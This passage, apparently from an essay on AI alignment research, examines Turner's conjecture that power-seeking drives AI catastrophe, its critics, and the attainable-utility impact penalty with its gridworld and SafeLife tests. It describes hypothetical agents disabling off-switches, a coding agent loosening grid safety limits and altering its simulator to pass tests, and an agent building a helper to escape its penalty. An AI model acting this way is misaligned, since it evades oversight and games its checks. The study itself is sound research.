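The first claim is that a catastrophe for humanity requires people to lose control, and the second is that an agent that takes control is seeking power. Turner was fairly sure of the second claim and could cite earlier writing by Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor for the first. Christiano had argued that AI catastrophes come mostly from systems that fail to pursue, on our behalf, subgoals that are useful for a broad range of values. Taylor expected most of the alignment problem to consist of keeping the long-term balance of power in humanity's favour.

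Power-seeking hurts other agents even without ill will. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Most things Ogre might want to do need resources, which Giant guards to protect its own position, so Ogre can always gain by dethroning Giant. They are rivals even though their reward functions are identical, like two people who each want to drink as much coffee as possible from the same pot. Most agents aren't pure power-seekers, but Turner thinks agents with other goals usually compete for resources in the same way.

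The word "tend" leaves room for exceptions. An "evil" goal, one that values harming people for its own sake, has a catastrophic optimal policy even without power as a motive. Another unaligned goal might make doing nothing the only optimal policy, which Turner counts as harmless. One commenter noted that switching a system that protects the Earth from asteroids to that goal could itself be catastrophic. Turner also allows for accidents, such as an AI that mismanages the power grid and sets off a nuclear war. But his claim is about why catastrophic policies are optimal, and he thinks the reason is usually the pursuit of power.

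Joe Collman argued that the wording doesn't express what Turner means. He compared it with the sentence "People teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen", which is true but doesn't imply that they would live if they had oxygen, since other conditions on the Moon would still kill them. Collman proposed saying instead that if the optimal policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, the reason is power-seeking. He worried that readers would accept the weaker original statement and then draw conclusions that only the stronger one supports. For example, a designer who removes the incentive to seek power prevents these catastrophes only if Collman's version is true.

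At the end of the series, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% probability. He added that catastrophes seem to be of two kinds, those that a goal rewards directly and those that it rewards through power. He also said that Victoria Krakovna, another researcher on impact measures, had opposing intuitions.

### Falling short while people stay in control

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) challenges the first of Turner's two claims, though it wasn't written about that claim. It argues that only a narrow range of likely futures achieves most of the value that humanity could achieve. The essay belongs to a series on how good a future humanity can expect if it survives, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-term future might go. Its standard is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is "mostly great" if it reaches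 at least half that value, and extinction counts as 0.

Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with Turner, starting with how value adds up. Turner thinks of value as roughly a sum, so a loss in one place leaves the rest intact. They suggest that it may be more like a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If a future scored 1 on four of five factors and 0.1 on the fifth, the average would be 0.82 but the product would be only 0.1, so on their view that one flaw would remove nine tenths of the value.

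In the toy model, a future's value is the product of several factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one in the top thousandth scores about 0.48. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure anything about the real future. The model is meant to show how a world could do well on most counts and still miss most of what was possible.

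Many of their examples involve no loss of human power. A rich and peaceful society might treat vast numbers of digital beings as property, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. It might fill the world with blissful machines, which would be a triumph if only conscious experience matters but a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter too. The people in charge could be content with any of these outcomes. If these outcomes are losses, they are value-specific, because they are bad according to some conceptions of the good but not others. The mistreatment of digital beings is an exception, since a being that is owned and can't act for itself may be unable to achieve much of anything.

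Great futures are also hard to reach on views that add up value across star systems. On these views, losing one system removes only that system's value, as Turner would expect. But Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so an ideal civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value.

Putting an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make great futures easy to reach. If goods and bads have separate limits, a small share of bad things across an enormous civilisation can add up to enough to spoil it. "No Easy Eutopia" does identify one family of views on which great futures are easy to reach, where a low limit applies to the balance of good and bad that humanity itself produces. It considers these views implausible for other reasons, including that a tiny change in the balance between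 vast amounts of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

All this undermines Turner's first claim less than it may seem to, because the essays address a different question. *No Easy Eutopia* considers how good the likely futures would be if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones. Attainable utility assumes the best available plan, so a goal can have high attainable utility even if only one plan in a billion achieves it, as long as people can carry it out. Forethought's sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, makes a similar point with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but powered flight is common because engineers aimed for it.

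The essays do count against reading the claim to mean that people who stay in control will probably get what they want. In the first essay of Forethought's series, MacAskill says he is close to putting the chance of survival this century above 80% and the expected value of a surviving future below a tenth of the best feasible. At exactly 80% and a tenth, the overall expected value is 8% of the best feasible. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of surviving futures would raise it to 16%. If figures like these are roughly right, people could keep control and still lose more through their own choices than through any takeover.

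Such losses can also become permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0 but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If an undamaged future is worth 1, refusing gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting gives 0.95. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would still accept. A 5% loss is too small to be a catastrophe in Turner's sense, so his conjecture doesn't cover it. The essay also imagines an immortal dictator who learns what is truly valuable and doesn't care. Everyone else would then be like the settlers outside the fort, with no power to rebuild, even though a human would still be in control.

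### Catastrophe without a bid for power

Turner's second claim requires that AI agents that take control do so for the sake of power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives catastrophe from other premises. In its model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes but gives the agent an imperfect proxy for it. The agent knows its environment well and chooses the policy that scores highest on the proxy. The paper defines catastrophe as the true value falling below a safety threshold, without reference to power.

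They set the threshold between two baselines. One is the expected value of the best policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The other is the expected value of competently pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's, which is much lower in the cases that concern them. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the images it wanted. The danger comes from competence, since a clumsy agent can't do much harm.

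Their main theorem gives the least amount of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

- r* is the true reward function and r̂ is the proxy.
- I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between them, measured in bits.
- p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over environments.
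- V† is the safety threshold.
- q is the expected true value of pursuing the best unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities V† and q. It grows as q gets closer to 0.

If safe outcomes are rare, the designer needs many bits to specify one. If each outcome is seldom attainable, the designer also needs a long list of alternatives, which explains the factor 1/p. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a realistic coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

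The size of the bound depends heavily on these guesses. With V† at 0.5, q at 0.01 and p at one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if q or p is far smaller. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment to later work.

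None of the theorem's conditions involves resources or control over other agents, and the paper discusses power-seeking only in its survey of earlier research. The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its designers reward it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Together, these changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

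A large blackout would be an objective catastrophe for the people it affected, because nearly all their plans depend on electricity. But the agent didn't cause it by acquiring power in Turner's sense, since loosening a sensor limit helps with one peculiar goal and is useless for most others. The example therefore shows that an objective catastrophe can result from a motive other than gaining power, although Turner's conjecture links the two.

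Someone who accepts the conjecture could answer that this agent isn't yet optimal. Human engineers would notice the danger and restore the limits, which would increase the outage count. An agent that planned far enough ahead would try to stop them, so it would be seeking power after all. If the engineers kept control, they could also repair the grid, so humanity's long-term prospects would stay reasonably good. The model can't show whether this answer is right. Its outcomes are whole courses of events, so a bad outcome already includes any failure to recover, but the theorem doesn't establish whether people failed because the agent had shut them out.

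Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimisation can be useful. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy gives better results than the uninformed baseline, provided the agent stays close enough to the uninformed policies. Staying close to them limits how hard the agent pursues its proxy in general, whereas Turner wants to remove the agent's incentive to gain power in particular. In the grid example, only limiting optimisation in general would clearly help.

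### What the power theorems leave open

Another part of the conjecture is that unaligned goals tend to produce catastrophe. Turner's theorems about POWER make this more plausible, since for most permutations of a goal the agent does best by keeping its options open. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned how much follows from these theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and a later version, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

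Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict catastrophe, one has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Agents that merely want to be better placed to achieve their goals may have benign goals, such as saving the whales.

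Thorstad first objects that the theorems suggest a different conclusion, which is that an agent will tend to avoid being switched off. This helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that optimal agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad thinks this step needs its own argument.

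His next objection replaces the single state in which the agent is switched off with an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If it cares mainly about the long run and could settle permanently in any of a hundred states, 95 of them in Dreamland, then its favourite state is in Dreamland for 95% of the permutations of its goal. In those cases it goes there and leaves humanity alone. If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown relies on such a count. The prediction also depends on how finely the world is divided into states, as did the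 apparent generality of the loss of the pebbles.

Thorstad's last objection is that the permutations may have little to do with any real agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had that goal. Adding more crimes to the list of outcomes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Training may likewise make some goals much more probable than their permutations.

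This last objection seems right about the theorems, and Turner and his co-authors had conceded part of it in their footnote on likelier permutations. Thorstad's evidence that training will produce decent goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. That answer is evidence that the model can recognise the moral objection, but much weaker evidence of what a far more capable agent would do while pursuing a goal over months. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Collman's version of the conjecture could be true even if all three objections hold, because it concerns only why catastrophic policies are catastrophic, not how common they are.

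Turner later added a warning that his post treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now considers a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. He writes that in training, a reward often acts like a learning rate for each piece of data, a number that sets how strongly that piece changes the system. A system rewarded for making paperclips need not want paperclips or reward. The definitions of the two kinds of catastrophe still hold, since they use reward functions only to describe what an agent wants. But the conjecture is about the optimal policies of reward functions, so to apply it to a trained system, one would first have to find out what goals, if any, the training had produced.

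## Whether an impact penalty can detect value impact

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is Turner's method for discouraging an AI agent from doing damage that its designers forgot to rule out. The agent earns reward for its task but is penalized whenever it changes how well it could achieve certain auxiliary goals, which nobody asks it to pursue. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested the method with randomly chosen auxiliary goals, which carry no information about what people care about. The penalty would presumably be large for an event that harms nearly every goal, but it is less clear how large it would be for an event that harms only one narrow kind of goal.

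### How the penalty works

The designer supplies the auxiliary goals as reward functions, and the agent learns how well it could achieve each of them. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the attainable utility of the i-th goal if the agent takes action a in state s and afterwards does whatever is best for that goal. One of the available actions, written ∅, is to do nothing. AUP then replaces the agent's reward R with a new one:

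- PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
- SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY adds up how far the action shifts each attainable utility compared with doing nothing. Dividing by SCALE turns this total into a proportion, so the size of the units used for the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent loses for a given proportion. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's estimate of how wrong R might be.

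Suppose a robot stands at the fork between the lake and the summit. Its auxiliary goals are swimming and climbing, and γ is 0.9. If it waits for one step, it can still go either way, so each goal is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. If it steps to the lake, swimming is worth 9 and climbing 0. The changes are 0.9 and 8.1, so PENALTY is 9, SCALE is 16.2, and the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is about 0.56. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the step lowers the robot's reward by about 0.37.

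The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalise the robot for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the comparison were with a world in which the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the intact vase would keep adding to the penalty.

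The penalty counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses, so that it discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the designers would switch the agent off when it does nothing, hiding from them raises its attainable utility for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

### A bet on correlated goals

*Conservative Agency* treats reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and write a better one. Early mistakes are tolerable as long as the agent hasn't made the correct goal unachievable by the time the designers can state it. The correct goal doesn't have to be among the auxiliary goals. AUP relies on the attainable utilities of different goals being correlated, so that an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will usually preserve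 its ability to achieve the correct one.

Everyday examples give this bet some support. Turner and colleagues point out that an hour spent reading their paper is an hour not spent woodworking. In their factory examples, spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders production of every kind of widget it could have made. They also say a broken vase interferes with every objective that involves vases, but this supports the bet less well because few goals involve vases.

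AUP in effect assumes that most of the harm an agent could do to its designers' real goal would be objective impact. The correlation fails when an event has pure value impact on the designers, because their goal suffers and most others don't. The assumption resembles Turner's claim that most human catastrophes are objective, but it is stronger, since the penalty is also supposed to prevent ordinary breakages.

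### Five gridworlds

The 2019 experiments used gridworlds, small grids where a robot can move in four directions or do nothing. Each of the 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The robot usually earned 1 for reaching a goal square. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect being tested, but the robot couldn't observe this penalty.

| Gridworld | Side effect | Who loses or gains |
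|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Anyone who needs the crate elsewhere loses |
| Damage | Bumping into a human who paces up and down | The human loses, whatever his goals |
| Correction | Disabling the robot's off-switch | The robot gains, for almost any goal |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then letting it break | People who want the vase lose |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | The person waiting for the pallet loses |

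An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the human and disabled the switch. A model-free AUP agent, which learns by trial and error and looks one step ahead, avoided every side effect except disabling the switch. An AUP agent that had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests.

The model-free agent failed Correction because its penalty compared each action with doing nothing for only one step. If an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the robot stays switched on, and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, since the robot could still disable the switch on the next. The difference is only 1, although the real alternative to disabling the switch is being off for good. The planning agent compares acting and then waiting with waiting throughout, so its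 penalty includes the whole effect. One-step comparison would miss slow damage to narrow goals for the same reason. A robot that turns off the water in a greenhouse could turn it on again a moment later, so its penalty would be small even if it left the water off.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good results. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence for their bet, since without correlation one would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before getting one that resembled "don't have side effects". It is good evidence about gridworlds, but the crate makes up a large part of the world in Options, and every state includes its position. Once the crate is stuck, the robot can never again reach any state in which the crate is elsewhere, and nearly every random goal assigned high rewards to some of those states. A stuck crate therefore harms nearly every goal in Options,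 while in a warehouse it would harm only a few.

Damage and Correction involve objective impact. Offset and Interference test whether a badly designed penalty gives the robot perverse incentives, and the ordinary agent, which has no penalty, passed both. None of the five gridworlds contains a loss that matters to only one goal in a world with many other things in it.

### Green cells in SafeLife

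Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP in a much larger setting called SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It is rewarded for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and what happens to the green patterns in its way doesn't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have been had the agent never acted.

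The experiment used only one auxiliary goal. While the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress the screen image into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward and 3.9 million learning its task under the penalty. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the same task without the penalty.

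| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These figures are less reliable than they look. The agents were tested on levels they had trained on, and the results varied with the set of levels. In separate tests on the easy building task, AUP at the same settings had just over half of PPO's side effects, well above the 28% in the table. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. A cruder method that penalised every departure from the initial state protected the green cells better on two of the tasks, though it earned less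 reward.

Still, this is the closest the experiments come to detecting value impact. Destroying green patterns is a narrow loss for someone who wants only green patterns, and nobody had told the agent that green mattered. Turner and his co-authors suspect that the penalty worked because destroying patterns lowers the attainable utility of a wide range of goals. If so, the harm was fairly general from the agent's position. The compression network also took the brightness of a shrunken screen image as input, and that probably changes a lot when a green pattern disappears. The test would have been harder if the valued objects had been a few specks that hardly affected the image.

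### The penalty for losing the pebbles

The four-outcome example applies the penalty to a world with more in it. Suppose an AUP agent is about to take an action that will make the pebbles vanish, turn them into obsidian, or destroy everything except the garden. Doing nothing would leave all four outcomes available. With very many random auxiliary goals and γ close to 1, PENALTY/SCALE is the average size of the change in attainable utility divided by the average attainable utility after doing nothing. The average size of the change was 0.05 if the pebbles vanish, 0.067 if they turn into obsidian, and 0.3 if only the garden survives. The average attainable utility after doing nothing was 0.8.

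| Event | 4 outcomes | 100 outcomes | n outcomes | Loss to a goal that wants only pebbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 1/n² | 1 |
| Replacement | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 2/(n(n + 2)) | 1 |
| Collapse | 0.38 | 0.495 | (n − 1)/(2n) | 1 |

As the number of outcomes, n, grows, the penalty for either narrow event shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the pebble lover's loss stays at 1. One factor of 1/n comes from the share of goals for which pebbles are the best outcome, and the other from how small the loss is for those goals.

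If the penalty counted only losses, and not the gains to goals that favour obsidian, the replacement would score 0.04 with four outcomes, which is less than the disappearance would score. But an agent with that penalty would again have no reason to leave its off-switch alone.

Even an action that destroys many outcomes scores low when the auxiliary goals are this easy to satisfy. If an action destroys k of the n outcomes, PENALTY/SCALE is k/(n(n − k + 1)). Destroying 30 outcomes out of 100 scores 0.004, and destroying 90 scores 0.08, about the same as swapping pebbles for obsidian in the world with four.

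These figures are averages over very many goals. With 30 auxiliary goals and 100 outcomes, there is a 74% chance that none of the goals ranks pebbles highest, in which case the penalty for making the pebbles vanish is exactly zero. With five goals, the chance is 95%. A designer would need about 300 goals to have a 95% chance of including at least one that ranks pebbles highest.

The weight λ can't make up for such small numbers. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching its worksite, with γ at 0.996 and λ at 0.67 as in the gridworlds. The direct route destroys the pebbles, and a way round takes one step longer. The extra step costs the robot about 0.004 in delayed reward. In the world with 100 outcomes, the penalty for destroying the pebbles is about 0.00007, so the robot drives over them. With four outcomes the penalty is about 0.04, and the robot would go up to ten steps out of its way. (This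 leaves out any small penalties for the movements themselves.)

The designer would have to raise λ to about 40 to get the robot to take one extra step in the larger world. In the gridworld experiments, no AUP agent finished its task by reaching the goal square when λ was above 1. Reaching the square ended the episode, which left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty cancelled the reward. Turner and colleagues recommend lowering λ until the agent becomes useful. This is sensible if harmful plans have much more impact than useful ones, but the robot's route over the pebbles may have less measured impact than plugging itself in to recharge.

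A tiny penalty is enough to prevent a harm when the agent can avoid it without giving anything up. Turner argued in an early discussion of AUP that a slight penalty is reason enough to walk around a vase if the task doesn't require breaking it.

### What correlated goals would change

So far every outcome's reward has been independent of the others, which is unfavourable to AUP. Real goals are related, but this can raise or lower the penalty. If the garden needs pebbles for drainage and the harbour needs them for its sea wall, making the pebbles vanish removes three of the four outcomes, so the loss is no longer narrow and the penalty rises from 0.06 to 0.38. If every auxiliary goal assigns the same reward to pebbles as to gardens, the penalty falls to zero.

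If each auxiliary goal rewards a single outcome, and every outcome is equally represented, the penalty for the disappearance is 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 outcomes. Relative reachability, the earlier impact measure, in effect uses one such goal for every state. It would therefore be much more sensitive to the pebbles than a penalty based on uniformly random goals. It also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how reachable every state is from every other.

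A designer who suspects that pebbles matter can add a goal for them. If one of the 30 auxiliary goals rewards only pebbles and the rest are random, the disappearance scores about 0.034 with 100 outcomes, over 300 times as much as before and enough to justify a detour of five steps. *Conservative Agency* suggests something similar for real machines. An agent would be trained to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and those skills would then serve as auxiliary goals when it takes on a more ambitious job. The penalty would then cover anything that affects vases, cleanliness or widgets. But the designers have to know beforehand what to include, and they are unlikely to include the fern in the next valley.

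### Whose prospects the penalty measures

Value impact on a person is a fall in what *that person* can achieve, while AUP measures what the agent can achieve. The two can differ even if the auxiliary goals include the person's own goal. Suppose a household robot scans a family's photograph album and then burns it. The robot can reprint the pictures at any time, so its own ability to ensure they exist has hardly changed. The family's daughter can't reprint them, so she has lost them unless the robot offers to do it.

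Turner and colleagues prove a bound that shows the same thing. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the states' attainable utilities differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.97, the value in SafeLife, and k = 3, that is about 2.9 out of a possible 33. Easily reversible actions therefore carry small penalties, which is useful because it lets a robot move crates about and put them back without being penalized much. But the bound applies even if the agent never reverses its action.

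In SafeLife, the difference between preserving the agent's options and preserving people's options doesn't matter much. Turner later described the agent as the only interface through which people can affect the game, so if it keeps its own options open, it keeps theirs open too. He thought it an open question where that stops being true. It is clearly not true of a household robot, since the family managed their own affairs before it arrived.

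### Penalising only gains in power

Towards the end of "Reframing Impact", Turner proposed a version of AUP for very capable agents that drops the random goals and penalises the agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. The proposal is based on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, that unaligned goals lead to catastrophe because they give agents an incentive to seek power. If that is right, removing an agent's incentive to gain power also removes its incentive to cause a catastrophe.

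He gave up separate auxiliary goals because a clever agent might find a way round them. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival. The agent could build a machine that watches it and restrains it whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. Its measured ability to survive would stay the same while its real power grew without limit. The agent can't play that trick with its own goal, Turner argued, since it would be restraining itself from the thing it is trying to do. The penalty becomes

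λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

where V is the attainable utility of the agent's own goal and the denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step. Reductions in its ability cost nothing.

This version gives an agent no reason to avoid a narrow harm that brings it no power. Suppose two equally short tracks lead to a robot's worksite, and one of them crosses the last patch of the botanist's fern. Either track leaves the robot equally able to do its job, so the penalty is the same for both. The older version with random goals would at least have given the two tracks different penalties.

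The same is true of general harm when the agent doesn't benefit from it. Victoria Krakovna imagined an AI whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. If one of them escaped and caused a pandemic, the AI would be no better at designing viruses than before, so the formula would penalise it for reading biology textbooks but not for the pandemic. She also objected that someone who cares about the green patterns in SafeLife would find little comfort in knowing that the agent that destroyed them wasn't seeking power.

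Turner agreed that this version would do badly in SafeLife and said he had designed it for another problem. He argued that a superintelligent agent would realise that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. If designers can't stop such an agent from seeking power, they can't stop it from doing smaller damage either. It is reasonable to put power-seeking first, but the botanist's fern is then safe only if somebody with control over the robot notices and cares.

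Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that one can separate pursuing a goal over time from becoming better able to achieve it. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants plenty of paperclips but will fire him if he increases production capacity. Shah replied that this makes sense only because the employer has named what is forbidden, and asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine or find better steel. This version had also had little testing. Turner had tried it on the off-switch gridworld, where the agent left the switch alone as long as λ was above 0.125. The agent can also exploit a loophole by first building a second agent to restrain it, which makes later penalties vanish. A commenter called Ofer pointed this out, and the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong then explained it in detail.

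### Neutral, safe and useful

Shah argues more generally that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (not dependent on human values) and safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) while still allowing an AI to do useful work. Any two of these are easy to achieve together. For example, if the best possible plan is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, a penalty of 2 on every action except doing nothing is objective and safe, but the AI never does anything.

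Shah's example of a conflict is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that doesn't depend on human values would give the same result in that world as in ours, so it must either permit AlphaGo in both or forbid it in both. Shah didn't claim to have proved his view, but he wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain how it avoids this problem.

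The pebble example has the same conflict. With 100 outcomes and a λ low enough for the agent to do useful work, an agent with random auxiliary goals will destroy the pebbles to save a step. A λ high enough to protect them keeps the agent from doing that work. Adding a pebble goal solves this case, but it builds in somebody's values.

On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI alignment, host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna what, other than people caring about it, distinguishes deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city from effects people don't much mind. Krakovna said it was probably impossible to construct an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful in the way researchers want, and credited the point to Shah. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed impact penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They found the early results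 promising for some types of side effects but thought important problems remained, which they traced to basic design choices.

Turner first replied that human goals don't look like the Go example, and that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, if only by switching it off. He asked for an example of a terrible scenario with low objective impact and said he hadn't yet seen one. A commenter suggested that people might have the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner doubted that people hold this as an absolute rule, but he conceded that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations.

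This reply is strong if "safe" means safe from catastrophes for humanity, and it then relies on the same claim about human values as his conjecture. It doesn't address the losses of the botanist or the family with the album, which aren't catastrophes for humanity but are the kind of damage that side-effect penalties were originally meant to prevent.

He also pointed to people's reactions as a source of protection. If an action would lead people to switch the agent off, it lowers the agent's attainable utility for nearly every auxiliary goal, and the penalty is large. This could greatly increase the penalty for narrow harm. If trampling the fern raises the chance of shutdown by five percentage points, and a switched-off agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, the penalty rises by about 0.05, which is 500 times the direct penalty for losing one outcome in a hundred. But this works only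 if the people with the off-switch would find out and mind, and the agent predicts that they would. Shah was glad of the effect but noted that it depends on the environment. He added that, to the extent that it works, AUP gets its safety from human values after all.

In his last reply, Turner warned against concluding that something can't be done because nobody yet sees how. His reason was that researchers had called several problems with impact measures insoluble and then solved them by changing a design choice. Turner later said that Shah's three requirements were about the right ones.

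### Giving the agent information about values

If a neutral penalty misses narrow harm, the alternative is to find out what people value. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, treated side effects as a stand-in for harm to others and noted that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. It also suggested learning about side effects in one task and applying the lesson in another, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

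Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent could infer people's preferences from the state in which it finds the world. As Turner and colleagues describe the idea, if vases are intact in a room where people walk about, those people must have taken care to avoid them, so the agent should too. This inference doesn't depend on how many goals involve vases, so the method suits narrow values better than using random goals does. A fern with a fence and a label around it would be safe even if only one person cared about it.

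The method might miss the botanist's interest in a fern she had studied without touching, because that interest would have left no trace. It might also fail to distinguish the photograph album from the old telephone directories next to it, since both have sat in the cupboard for years. Unlike AUP, the method assumes that the correct reward is a weighted sum of features of the world. Under that assumption, the album's value can't depend on whether the uncle still has his scans unless somebody has made the combination of album and scans a separate feature.

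Another approach, empathic deep Q-learning (2019), preserves the attainable utility of another agent in the same environment. This would handle the case of the robot that burned the album after scanning it, because the penalty would depend on what the daughter can achieve rather than what the robot can. But the designers still need to know her goal. If they don't, and protect her average prospects over random goals instead, they are protecting her POWER, which falls by only 0.0001 when she loses the one outcome she wanted out of 100.

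Knowing everyone's goals wouldn't be enough either, because someone has to decide how to combine them. If a robot averages over a village of 1,000 people and only the botanist cares about the fern, destroying it lowers average attainable utility by at most 0.001. At a λ of 0.67, the robot wouldn't take even one extra step to avoid that loss.

Robust optimisation, an older technique, does the opposite. It picks the plan with the best worst-case result across a set of possible reward functions. If the set includes the botanist's goal, her loss counts in full, however few people share that goal. But Turner and colleagues rejected this technique for their purposes because it requires the designer to supply a reasonable set of goals. If the set is too small, it leaves out the botanist's goal. If it includes every possible goal, the robot has no acceptable plan, because anything it does will be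 disastrous for some goal. Two goals are enough to cause this problem on the beach with the pebble hoarder and the pebble hater, since leaving the pebbles in heaps gives the hater nothing and removing them all gives the hoarder nothing.
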